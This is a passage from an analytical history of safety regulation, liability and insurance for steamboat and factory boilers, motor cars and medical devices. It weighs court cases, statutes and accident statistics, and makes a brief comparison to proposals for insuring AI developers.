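Passing inspection did not protect an owner from being sued. In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co*, a New York court held that an official certificate that a boat met the federal rules was only evidence, which a jury could weigh against the opinion of other qualified people, and not a complete defence. In modern terms, federal regulation of steamboats did not preempt lawsuits.

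### Did the 1852 Act save lives?

Langlois and colleagues made an unusually good attempt to answer this. They combined a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled, which gives a rate of explosions per person-mile for every year from 1825 to 1860. Multiplying their rates by their traffic figures gives these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
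|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–37 | 49 | 453 | 20.4 | 189 |
| 1839–44 | 48 | 366 | 9.9 | 76 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 8.6 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

In the eight years after the 1852 Act, explosions and deaths both fell by about half, although traffic rose by more than 70 per cent. Deaths per explosion hardly changed, so the improvement came from preventing explosions.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, however, because boats were also getting safer for reasons other than the law. The explosion rate also halved after 1838, when inspections were close to useless. Langlois and colleagues use a statistical model to control for a steady trend over time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They find no detectable effect from the 1838 Act, but estimate that the 1852 Act made the explosion rate about 65 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

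They also projected the earlier trends forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. Their projection implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. If the projection is right, better technology would eventually have delivered much of the same improvement, but the Act delivered it sooner.

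The model cannot fully separate the Act's benefit from any sudden benefit of several inventions that spread just before 1852. They included clear glass water gauges, boiler ends made of wrought iron instead of brittle cast iron, and the "doctor" pump, which had its own engine and could feed a boiler while the boat was at the dock. But when Langlois and colleagues moved the supposed date of the change to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared.

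However, the model may attribute too much to the earlier trend. Most of the progress before the Act came in the 1830s. Between 1839–44 and 1845–52, the explosion rate fell only slightly and the death rate rose, which makes it harder to believe that the problem was being solved without the Act.

Langlois and colleagues conclude by suggesting that federal research may have mattered more than federal rules. This is possible, especially since the 1852 Act relied on knowledge from that research. But their model includes no measure of research, and the evidence they present better supports the importance of the rules.

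### The *Sultana* and the 1871 Act

The worst explosion came on 27 April 1865, thirteen years after the reform, when the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the death toll vary. *Boiler Wrecks* puts it at over 1,700, which would be more than the total killed in all the western explosions from 1845 to 1852.

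The boat had a badly repaired boiler and was grossly overloaded. The 1852 Act already required inspectors to reject unsafe boilers and limited passenger numbers on long voyages. *Boiler Wrecks* blames corruption and patchy enforcement, which seems right, because a stricter boiler test would not have helped if officials were willing to ignore the result.

Congress responded in 1871 with the *Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. It put a supervising inspector-general in charge of the service and removed local inspectors who lacked the required qualifications. No one with a financial interest in a steamboat, or in a patented safety device that the law required, could serve. The Act also extended inspection to ferries, tugs and freight boats, which the 1852 Act had left out.

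The Act also let the supervising inspectors make technical rules, which had the force of law once the Treasury approved them, so Congress no longer had to pass a new statute to update the rules as engineers learned more. Congress still set some technical limits in the Act itself. For instance, the stress on a boiler's plates could not exceed one sixth of the strength stamped on them. For a 42-inch boiler with quarter-inch plates stamped at 60,000 pounds, the formula given earlier gives a maximum pressure of about 119 pounds.

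*Boiler Wrecks* concludes from this history that vague rules fail and that detailed rules need a central body to enforce them. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but the note gives no accident figures for the years after 1871, and the large measured improvement came under the earlier, more local system.

The 1871 Act also ended the presumption of negligence when it repealed the whole 1838 Act by name. Langlois and colleagues say Congress dropped the presumption in 1852 at the owners' request, but the 1852 Act repealed only earlier provisions that conflicted with it, and the Ohio judges in Murphy's case still called the presumption "the law of the land".

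### On land: Losee's boiler

None of these laws applied to factory boilers, so their victims had only the general law of accidents. Two New York decisions of 1873 show what it offered them.

The Saratoga Paper Company ran a mill at Schuylerville, next to several buildings owned by a man named Losee. The mill's boiler exploded and flew onto his property. He sued the company, two of its directors and the Clutes, who had made the boiler. Earl recounts in the final decision in *Losee v. Buchanan* that the judge at the first trial dismissed the claim against the Clutes but held the other defendants liable whether or not they had been negligent. A higher court ordered a new trial on the question of negligence. The second jury found the company negligent and cleared the directors.

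Losee argued that the directors should pay anyway, because they had managed the business. Earl rejected this argument, along with *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a recent English decision that made a mill owner pay without proof of fault when his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. He reasoned that society needed factories and machinery, and that a neighbour who suffered an unavoidable accident was compensated by his share of the general benefit. The argument resembles Shaw's claim that a railway worker's wages paid him for the danger. But Losee shared the benefits of cheap paper with everyone else in New York and bore the boiler's damage to his buildings alone.

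The jury found the company that owned the factory negligent, although lawyers often cite the case as one in which a blameless factory owner escaped liability. Losee therefore had a valid claim against the company, but whether he could collect would depend on its remaining assets.

Losee also sued the boiler's makers, the Clutes, in *Losee v. Clute*. There was evidence that they had built the boiler badly and from poor iron. They also owned shares in the paper company and knew what the boiler was for. The court still held that they owed Losee nothing, because their duty was to the company that had bought the boiler. This was the rule of privity, which required a person suing a manufacturer to have a contract with it. Courts made an exception for things that were dangerous in themselves, such as a mislabelled poison, but did not extend it to a boiler.

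The Clutes were in the best position to choose good iron, but under *Clute* a neighbour could not make them pay if they failed to do so. Judges eventually changed this rule in a case about a motor car.

### Insurers who inspected

Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* contrasts France, which set official safety standards for boilers, with Britain, which left the matter to industrialists. British mill owners formed the Manchester Steam Users' Association in the 1850s. Members paid a subscription, and the association's engineers regularly examined their boilers. At first it sold only inspection, but commercial companies soon offered inspection and insurance together.

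The practice of combining boiler insurance with inspection reached the United States in 1866, the year after the *Sultana* disaster, when a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Design World, an engineering magazine, credits the company's inspectors with setting high standards for building and examining boilers.

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent explosions that an inspector paid a five-dollar fee lacked. Suppose each insured boiler has a 1-in-500 chance of exploding in a year, and an explosion costs the insurer $10,000. The expected claims are $20 a boiler. If an $8 inspection prevents three quarters of the explosions, expected claims fall to $5, and the insurer's total cost, including the inspection, falls to $13. The insurer can also refuse to cover an owner who ignores its advice. Some advocates of AI insurance hope insurers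 and auditors will do the same for AI developers.

The insurer's incentive to inspect depends on how much of the loss it covers. If the policy in this example paid just $3,000, for damage to the owner's factory, expected claims would be $6 and the inspection would save $4.50. An $8 inspection would then not be worthwhile for the insurer, even if an explosion would also wreck the houses next door. Rules like those in the *Losee* cases made this problem worse, because an owner who did not have to pay the neighbours had less reason to buy insurance that covered them.

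Insurance was also voluntary, and the most careless owners were the least likely to buy it. In 1897, three decades after Hartford Steam Boiler opened, the company recorded 365 boiler explosions in the United States, an average of one a day. Private inspection had left a large problem unsolved, although the count does not show that boilers had become more dangerous, because industry had grown enormously.

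### Brockton and the boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The boiler shot up through the wooden building, which collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Engineers traced the failure to a crack in a lap seam, a joint where the edge of one plate overlaps another. A boiler with such a seam is not perfectly round, so the metal beside the seam bends slightly whenever the pressure changes. Over the years a crack can grow on the side of the plate that an inspector cannot see.

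Better inspection was therefore not enough. Manufacturers had to stop building large boilers with lap seams, and that required a design rule. In 1907 Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules, with members drawn from boiler manufacturers, users, insurers and operating engineers. The board wrote binding construction standards, and Ohio followed a few years later.

Manufacturers sold boilers across the country and might soon have to satisfy a different set of rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had published a boiler code in 1884, but it explained how to test a boiler's performance, not how to build one. In 1911 the society appointed a committee to write a construction code, which it published in 1915. The code required a stronger joint, with straps covering the seam on both sides, for any boiler shell more than 36 inches across.

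ASME's engineers wrote the code but had no power to make anyone follow it. States and cities gave it legal force by adopting it. Inspectors employed by insurers did much of the checking, and the insurers had a financial interest in seeing that owners complied. The drawback was that the industry had a large say in its own regulation.

Boiler explosions on land became much rarer during the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much the code contributed. Steel had been replacing wrought iron since the late nineteenth century. Many factories were also switching to water-tube boilers, which heat water in narrow tubes, so a single failure usually releases less energy. There is no figure for land boilers as useful as the person-miles for steamboats, and explosion counts mean little without the number of boilers in use.

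Better steel cannot be the whole explanation, though, because an owner can use stronger plates to run the boiler at a higher pressure rather than to widen the margin of safety. Doubling both the strength of the plates and the pressure leaves the margin unchanged. Manufacturers did raise pressures as steel improved, but the code limited how far they could go by requiring a new boiler to withstand at least five times its working pressure.

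## Motor cars, 1865–1998: drivers, insurers and manufacturers

Most cars belonged to private people. A railway company could usually pay damages, but a motorist who crippled a pedestrian often could not. Much of the early law on cars was therefore an attempt by courts and legislatures to find someone who could pay, first the car's owner and then an insurer. Manufacturers owed very little to the people their cars injured until 1916, and the law on their liability developed separately.

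### Red flags and traction engines

Britain began regulating self-propelled road vehicles before anyone had built a petrol car. In the 1860s, Parliament was worried about steam traction engines, some of which weighed fourteen tons, frightened horses and blocked narrow lanes. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required each to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Railway companies and the horse-carriage trade, which stood to lose customers, wanted strict limits.

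Parliament stopped requiring the flag nationally in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles from that rule and raised the speed limit to fourteen miles an hour.

The Act made road vehicles useless for fast travel, but it could have held back petrol cars for about eleven years at most, because Karl Benz did not build his until 1885. Critics often overstate this delay by saying that the Act deprived Britain of a thirty-year lead in making cars. The Act's drafting was a clearer mistake, because it treated all self-propelled vehicles alike. A one-ton car in 1895 was subject to rules written for a fourteen-ton engine.

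English judges were also strict with the owners of traction engines. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from an engine set fire to a haystack, and the court made the owner pay without proof of negligence. Lord Bramwell reasoned that if an owner could not earn enough from a machine to pay for the damage it did, the public was better off without it. A century later, Shavell similarly argued that strict liability discourages activities that cost more than they are worth.

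The same courts refused to extend the rule to motor vehicles. In *Wing v. London General Omnibus Company*, a woman hurt her foot when a motor bus skidded on a greasy road at about five miles an hour and hit a lamp post. She argued that a bus with a known tendency to skid was a dangerous machine, but the Court of Appeal required proof of negligence, and she lost. British drivers are still liable only for negligence.

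### Owners and the people who drove their cars

Many Americans disliked the first cars. Mobs in New York City attacked cars at least thirteen times in 1904, according to *Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl, 2020), which compares the arrival of cars with that of self-driving vehicles. Connecticut had passed the first state motor vehicle law in 1901. By 1907 state laws varied so much that the industry asked Congress for a federal registration law to replace them.

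Pearl argues that cost, convenience and taste did more than law to replace the horse. By 1912 New York had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages, though nobody had banned horses. This is a good explanation of why people bought cars, but it does not settle who should have paid when a car hit someone.

In September 1905, a nineteen-year-old named Pybus drove a borrowed car at speed into a group of children skating in an Atlanta street and killed a boy named Branch Lewis. The boy's mother sued the car's owner and the men who ran the garage where he kept it. Her lawyers compared cars to ferocious animals, whose keepers are strictly liable. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), the Court of Appeals of Georgia rejected the comparison and said the real danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them".

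Mrs Lewis could sue Pybus, who had been convicted of involuntary manslaughter. But the car's owner owed her nothing, because Pybus was neither his employee nor his agent.

Other courts agreed. In *Steffen v. McNaughton*, a Wisconsin court attributed the danger to careless drivers and cited decisions from several states. The Washington Supreme Court called a car "a dangerous instrumentality" in one opinion, but retracted this when it reheard the case in *Moore v. Roddie* (1919), explaining that it had meant a car driven carelessly.

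Florida, by contrast, held the car's owner liable. An employee of the Southern Cotton Oil Company negligently drove one of its cars into a man named Anderson, and a jury awarded Anderson $7,500. The company admitted the driver's negligence but denied that it was responsible for him. In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Supreme Court of Florida upheld the award. It accepted that cars in a garage were "almost as harmless as canary birds", but held that anyone who let another person take one on the road was liable for that person's negligence.

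The court relied heavily on statistics. A leading textbook on motor law had concluded that cars were not dangerous, partly because they had caused only five deaths in Chicago in 1905. In 1919 they killed 420 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago, about twice as many as the railroads did. Later editions dropped the 1905 figure but kept the conclusion.

These numbers show that cars were doing much more harm in total, but not that each car had become more dangerous. The court itself quoted a report that deaths had risen almost exactly in proportion to the number of cars. A better argument for the Florida rule is that owners choose who drives their cars and are more likely than borrowers to be able to pay damages.

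The rule extended vicarious liability beyond employment, but the victim still had to prove that the driver was negligent. According to *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), only Florida's courts had applied the theory to cars. Courts elsewhere sometimes held parents liable by treating a child who drove the family car as the parent's agent, and some legislatures made owners liable for anyone who drove with their permission. In 2005 Congress exempted car-rental companies from this kind of liability unless they had been negligent themselves.

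### Making motorists insure

Owner liability was worth little if the owner was also poor. Gifford notes that only 27 per cent of American cars had liability insurance in 1929. A committee at Columbia University found that 79 per cent of people permanently disabled by an uninsured car received nothing, compared with 4 per cent when the car was insured. After fatal accidents, payments covered the funeral and medical bills in 77 per cent of insured cases and 7 per cent of uninsured ones. These gaps are so large that whether the driver had insurance probably mattered more to most victims than how well they could prove negligence.

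States tried two remedies in 1925. PropertyCasualty360's *A condensed history of personal auto insurance* (2023) describes one, a Connecticut law that required a driver involved in a serious accident to prove that they could pay claims of at least $10,000 for death or injury. The law applied only after an accident, so the first victim might still be left with nothing. By 1935 twenty-nine jurisdictions had financial responsibility laws of this general type.

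From January 1927, nobody could register a car in Massachusetts without insurance of at least $5,000 for one injured person and $10,000 for one accident. Blanchard, in *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*, explains that the insurer had to pay a victim's judgment even if the motorist had lied to get the policy or broken its terms. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the motorist.

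The law seems to have encouraged people to claim. Between 1927 and 1933 the number of claims per car rose by 38.9 per cent in Massachusetts but fell by 12.5 per cent in the rest of the country. Blanchard thought the law was probably responsible, though he could not say how much of the increase was fraud. Some of it may have come from people with genuine injuries who previously would have had nobody worth suing. The average claim also became smaller, so the total cost of claims per car rose only a little faster than elsewhere, by 34 per cent from 1927 to 1934 compared with 29 per cent.

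Compulsory insurance did little to reward careful driving. Massachusetts set premiums by the type of car and where its owner lived. In 1932 insurance for one class of car cost $90 in Chelsea and $19 in Pittsfield, so a careful driver in Chelsea paid nearly five times as much as a reckless one in Pittsfield. The state's insurance commissioner rejected a plan to charge careful drivers less, because such plans had not noticeably reduced accidents in other states. In Germany's industrial insurance groups, each firm likewise gained little from its own efforts to prevent accidents.

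Setting premiums was also political. One commissioner, Wesley Monk, resigned after the governor demanded lower rates than Monk thought correct. Over the law's first nine years, claims cost insurers 13 per cent more than the official premiums allowed for.

Denmark required insurance in 1918, and Britain followed in the Road Traffic Act of 1930. Astill's *Compulsory Automobile Insurance in Europe* (1959) shows that the British Act left many gaps. An insurer could refuse to pay because the motorist had misdescribed the risk or because the car was in bad mechanical condition. A few insurers went bankrupt. Parliament dealt with some of these problems in 1934 by stopping insurers from relying on certain common policy conditions to avoid paying victims.

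British insurers did not compensate victims of uninsured drivers until 1946, when they set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau. The bureau collected a levy from every motor insurer and paid judgments that no policy covered. It also usually made a voluntary payment to the victim of an untraced driver if there was little doubt that the driver had been at fault. Insurers agreed to the scheme partly to avoid a statutory fund.

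Judges could have made owners strictly liable, but they could not have ordered every motorist to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance is therefore fairly strong evidence that accident law needed additions, even though the insurance requirement left the negligence rule in place.

### No-fault and what it cost

The Columbia committee wanted to replace that rule as well. Its 1932 plan, modelled on workers' compensation, would have paid limited benefits to anyone hurt by a car, whoever was to blame. An administrative body would have decided the claims. No American state adopted the plan at the time.

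The idea of compensating crash victims regardless of fault returned in 1965, when two law professors, Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, proposed a compromise. Every owner would buy insurance that paid the medical bills and lost wages of people in the owner's car, and of pedestrians it hit, up to a modest limit. Only people with serious injuries could still sue for pain and suffering. Massachusetts adopted the first such law, which took effect in 1971. More than two dozen states had some kind of no-fault law by 1976, but no state has adopted one since, and several have repealed theirs.

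Supporters of no-fault had promised cheaper insurance, but Insurance Journal (2010) reported that injury costs were 12 per cent higher in no-fault states than in others in 1987, and 73 per cent higher in 2004. The figures come from RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, which attributes the higher costs mainly to growth in medical costs.

One reason was that many states defined a serious injury by the size of the medical bills. If a person can sue for pain and suffering once their bills pass $2,000, someone with bills of $1,700 has a good reason to see a chiropractor a few more times, because another $301 of treatment may allow a claim worth several thousand dollars. No-fault policies also typically paid before ordinary health insurance did, which shifted costs to car insurers.

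Insurance in no-fault states might be expensive for other reasons. Michigan, for example, required unlimited lifetime medical cover until 2020. Comparing a state before and after repeal is more informative. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that households spent 12 per cent less on car insurance after their state repealed no-fault. They were also buying less protection for themselves, so the saving overstates their gain. No-fault paid more of the people who were hurt, and paid them sooner.

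Economists have also worried that drivers who expect fewer lawsuits will drive less carefully. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that the first American no-fault laws had increased road deaths. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found no increase. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia did find an increase in a 2004 study of all fifty states from 1970 to 1998. Rose Anne Devlin found higher death rates in Quebec, which went further in 1978 and abolished injury lawsuits between motorists.

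Any effect of no-fault on deaths is difficult to separate from the effects of other changes. Most American states that adopted no-fault did so within a few years of the 1973 oil crisis, when petrol prices rose and the national speed limit fell to 55 miles an hour. Quebec introduced flat premiums at the same time as no-fault, which made driving cheaper for the riskiest motorists. A small increase in deaths is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it.

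### Germany and France

Germany and France kept lawsuits but made them easier for victims to win. Germany's motor vehicle statute of 1909 made a car's keeper, normally the person who ran it and paid for it, liable for injuries without proof of fault. The keeper could avoid liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable even with the greatest care and was not due to a defect in the car. In return, the statute capped damages at 50,000 marks for the death or injury of one person and excluded the car's passengers. A victim who wanted more had to sue under the ordinary law of fault. Germany did not require insurance until 1939, so for thirty years a victim could win a lawsuit and still not be paid.

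France's law of 5 July 1985 goes further for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. They recover full damages for an injury if a motor vehicle was involved in the accident, unless their own inexcusable fault was its only cause. Courts read this exception very narrowly, and it does not cover children under sixteen, people over seventy or severely disabled people, who lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the injury. An injured driver's own fault can still reduce or defeat their claim. The insurer must normally make an offer within eight months of the accident.

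The French system avoids the worst problem with American thresholds. It has no threshold, so an injured pedestrian does not need a larger medical bill to qualify for damages for pain. But full damages are expensive, and French motorists pay for them through their premiums.

### Settlement by formula

American states that never adopted no-fault ended up with a similar system in practice. Gifford relies here on H. Laurence Ross's 1970 sociological study of how insurance adjusters settled claims. Adjusters had too many cases to investigate in detail how carefully each driver had acted, so they mostly checked whether somebody had broken a traffic law. Claimants who could prove a financial loss were nearly always paid something, even if a court would probably have found against them.

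Adjusters and lawyers also used rules of thumb to set the settlement amount, often three times the medical bills. Someone with $3,000 in bills might settle for $9,000 without anyone examining how much pain they had suffered. The driver's policy limit was usually the practical maximum, because few drivers had other money worth pursuing.

Some law firms, which critics call settlement mills, later built their business on this routine. They advertise widely, accept almost any client and rarely go to trial. Some insurers settle these firms' cases in batches that mix weak and strong claims.

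Gifford concludes that routine car claims work more like workers' compensation than like the negligence system in textbooks. This seems right for minor collisions between two insured drivers. It is less true of a driver who hits a tree and has nobody to claim from, or of a pedestrian with a spinal injury whose losses are many times the driver's policy limit. A formula based on medical bills can also overpay minor injuries, for the same reason as a no-fault threshold.

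### From the mail coach to the Buick

Privity kept manufacturers out of most of these disputes. This was the rule under which Losee lost his suit against the makers of a faulty boiler, and it came from *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). A contractor had agreed with the Postmaster General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and lamed its driver, who worked for another contractor. The English judges held that the driver could not sue, because the promise to maintain the coach was not made to him. They feared that if he could, there would be no limit to who could sue over a broken contract.

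Privity made even less sense for cars, because manufacturers sold them to dealers. The dealer had a contract with the manufacturer but was rarely the person the car hurt. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood.

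In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care. Judge Cardozo extended the old exception for poisons and similar dangerous goods to any product that would foreseeably endanger life if carelessly made and that people other than the buyer would use without testing it again. A car easily met that description. Cardozo wrote that precedents "from the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel.

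Other states gradually followed, and Britain's highest court reached a similar result in 1932, in a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. This is the best example so far of judges correcting the general law without a statute. But the first ruling, in 1916, came seventy-four years after *Winterbottom*, and victims still had to prove that the manufacturer had been negligent.

### Strict liability for manufacturers

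Negligence could be very hard to prove against a factory. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle broke in a Californian waitress's hand. Most of the judges let her win under *res ipsa loquitur*, inferring negligence from the accident itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court should stop pretending that the case was about negligence. He argued that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it had been.

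Traynor gave three main reasons: consumers could not investigate how a factory worked, manufacturers were best placed to prevent defects, and a manufacturer could spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. For example, suppose a defect injures ten people for every million cars sold, and each loses $50,000. That loss may ruin an injured person, but the maker can cover all ten losses by adding fifty cents to the price of each car.

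No other judge joined Traynor's opinion in *Escola*, and the next big step came from contract law. In 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days later, when the car had gone 468 miles, she heard a crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. The front was too badly damaged for anyone to identify the fault, and the trial judge dismissed her negligence claim. The small print of the sales contract limited the warranty to replacing defective parts, and most American car manufacturers used the same terms.

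In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's highest court decided that the car came with an implied promise that it was reasonably fit to drive. Mrs Henningsen could rely on that promise although she had not signed the contract. The small print could not cancel it, because buyers had no real chance to bargain when the whole industry offered the same terms.

Traynor's view became law in California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a home workshop machine that his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and hit his forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to give notice of a breach of warranty. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, held that the delay did not matter because the claim was in tort. A manufacturer was strictly liable when a defect in its product injured someone, if it had sold the product knowing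 that people would use it without inspecting it for defects. By the mid-1980s almost every American state had adopted strict products liability.

### Designing for the crash

These decisions suited cases where a wheel or bolt was defectively made. They gave little guidance on a car that worked as its engineers intended but was badly designed for a crash. Manufacturers argued that they did not have to plan for collisions, because nobody buys a car to crash it. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1966.

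Another court disagreed two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors*. A head-on collision had driven the steering shaft of Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair backwards into his head. General Motors had not caused the collision, but the court reasoned that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving. Manufacturers therefore had to take reasonable care to design cars that did not make injuries needlessly worse.

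The manufacturer was responsible only for the extra injury. If a crash did $100,000 of harm but would have done $30,000 with a safer steering column, the manufacturer owed $70,000. This is sensible in principle but often difficult to apply, because an expert has to estimate how much harm the same crash would have done in a safer car. The rule also gave lawyers a wealthier defendant. Hyperdimensional complains that the driver who caused an accident may have no insurance or savings, so lawyers sue the car company instead.

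Congress had already acted on car design. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the Corvair and accused manufacturers of neglecting safety. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. The first standards covered seat belts, brakes, windscreens and steering columns. Manufacturers certified their own cars, and the government did not test each model before sale. Officials could test cars later and order action if they failed.

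The lawsuit in *Larsen* could compensate Larsen, but regulatory standards for steering columns already applied to all new cars built from January 1968, two months before the decision.

The Act stated that a manufacturer that met the standards could still be sued under state law. The US Supreme Court later limited this in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). It blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection.

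### Back towards fault

Strict liability was hard to apply to designs because courts needed a way to decide which designs were defective. They first asked whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works for steering that fails after ten days but works badly for a fuel tank's performance in a crash, because most people have no idea what to expect. In a 1967 case, Oregon judges concluded that a jury could only guess how much damage a truck should suffer from hitting a rock five or six inches across at speed.

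From the mid-1970s courts moved towards a risk-utility test, which compares the dangers of a design with the cost of making it safer. The test applies Hand's negligence formula to a whole line of products. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars and could fit a shield around each fuel tank for $12. The shields would prevent fifteen fires over the life of the cars, each of which would do $1 million of harm. They would cost $12 million and avert $15 million of losses, so a design without them is defective. If each shield cost $20, the total of $20 million would exceed the losses averted. The design would then not be defective, and a passenger burned in one of the fires would recover nothing on this ground.

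The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted a version of this test in its 1998 *Restatement* of products liability. Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often follow them. Under the 1998 version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. The plaintiff has to show that the alternative was technically feasible and practical when the manufacturer sold the product, and that it could have prevented or reduced the plaintiff's injury.

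Proving that an alternative design was possible usually means hiring engineers, so a good claim for a minor injury may not be worth bringing. Connecticut's highest court refused in 1997 to require such proof in every case, partly because of this burden. The *Restatement* also allows claims under the malfunction doctrine, so someone in Mrs Henningsen's position would not have to propose a better steering design.

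Products liability returned to fault more than the name "strict products liability" suggests. Gifford points out that most products litigation concerns designs and warnings, and that courts now judge warnings mainly by the dangers a manufacturer knew or should have known about. Strict liability remains for manufacturing defects, where it often leads to the same result as negligence because careful factories make fewer bad parts.

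Courts had begun to weigh the costs and benefits of designs by the mid-1970s, so for most products the strictest period of liability was fairly short. This weakens the argument that decades of strict liability stifled American industry. Hyperdimensional calls the liability revolution a failure and mentions the 1998 change in a note. Manufacturers may still have suffered from large damages awards and unpredictable juries, which a negligence rule would not have removed.

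### Who made driving safer?

Driving in the United States has become much safer per mile, according to federal figures:

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.1 |
| 1930 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 3.3 |
| 1998 | 1.6 |
| 2014 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 1.2 |

The death rate fell by about 4 per cent a year between 1921 and 1960, when manufacturers faced very little liability for their designs and no federal safety standards. It fell at about the same rate between 1966 and 1998, when they faced both design liability and federal standards. The decline did not obviously accelerate after the reforms of the 1960s.

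This does not prove that the reforms failed. Deaths per mile had stopped falling in the early 1960s, and the easiest improvements, such as paved roads and traffic lights, may already have been made. Deaths per mile also don't reflect how much more people were driving. Cars killed about 25 Americans per 100,000 in 1930 and 26 in 1972, so the risk to an average person had not fallen in forty years, but it fell by more than half afterwards.

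The evidence is better for particular safety devices. The federal road safety agency estimates that improvements in vehicles saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts. Manufacturers had introduced some of these devices before the government required them, so regulation doesn't account for all of the lives saved. Seat belts saved far more people once states began in the mid-1980s to fine those who didn't wear them.

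Liability and compulsory insurance paid large numbers of injured people, but it is much harder to establish how many lives liability saved. Lawsuits may have made manufacturers more cautious, but regulation, publicity and competition were pushing them in the same direction. Hyperdimensional says it is impossible to know how many lives strict liability saved. The effect of drivers' liability is also uncertain, as the disagreement over no-fault shows.

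Britain had about 0.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, less than half the American rate, although its drivers are liable only for negligence and its car manufacturers face far fewer lawsuits. Lower speeds, stricter enforcement and safer road design are more likely explanations than liability law.

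## Medical devices, 1976–2026: approval before sale and limits on lawsuits

Since 1976, the makers of the riskiest new medical devices have needed federal approval before selling them, whereas American car manufacturers certify their own models. Federal approval now also protects a device's maker from most lawsuits over it. Steamboat owners had no such protection, because courts treated an inspector's certificate only as evidence.

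### The Dalkon Shield

A 1938 federal law banned falsely labelled devices but let manufacturers introduce new ones without permission. The lack of a permission requirement mattered little while most devices were simple. But by the 1960s surgeons were implanting pacemakers and artificial heart valves, which could kill patients if they were defective.

The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive that a doctor placed in the womb. About 2.2 million American women used it between 1970 and 1974, according to the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). Its string was a sheathed bundle of fine fibres, and bacteria could travel up between them. By mid-1975 investigators had linked the device to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages. By early 1976 women had filed more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million.

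The manufacturer, A. H. Robins, went bankrupt in 1985, and a trust of about $2.5 billion eventually paid the victims. Tort law compensated many women, but slowly, and most of the lawsuits came after Robins had stopped American sales. A reviewer might have caught at least one problem earlier. Robins advertised a pregnancy rate of 1.1 per cent, which came from a study by one of the device's inventors, who had a financial interest in its sales.

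California began requiring approval before sale in 1970, and thirteen states had device laws by 1976. That year, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to approve devices. The Act also barred states from imposing any safety "requirement" on a device that was different from, or in addition to, the federal ones. Courts later disagreed for decades about whether "requirement" included lawsuits.

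### Three classes and a shortcut

The Act sorts devices by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages and examination gloves, which must meet general rules such as those on labelling. Class II includes powered wheelchairs, for which the FDA can also set performance standards. Class III, which includes replacement heart valves, is for devices that support life, prevent serious harm to health or pose an unreasonable risk of injury, if the rules for the first two classes cannot provide reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective.

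A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval from the FDA. The manufacturer submits its studies, the full design, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. In the 1980s the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The agency weighs the likely benefit to patients against the likely harm, so it may approve a device that can harm patients. Under a related procedure, it allowed a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those using it survived, because the children would probably have died without it. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, factory process or label that would affect safety.

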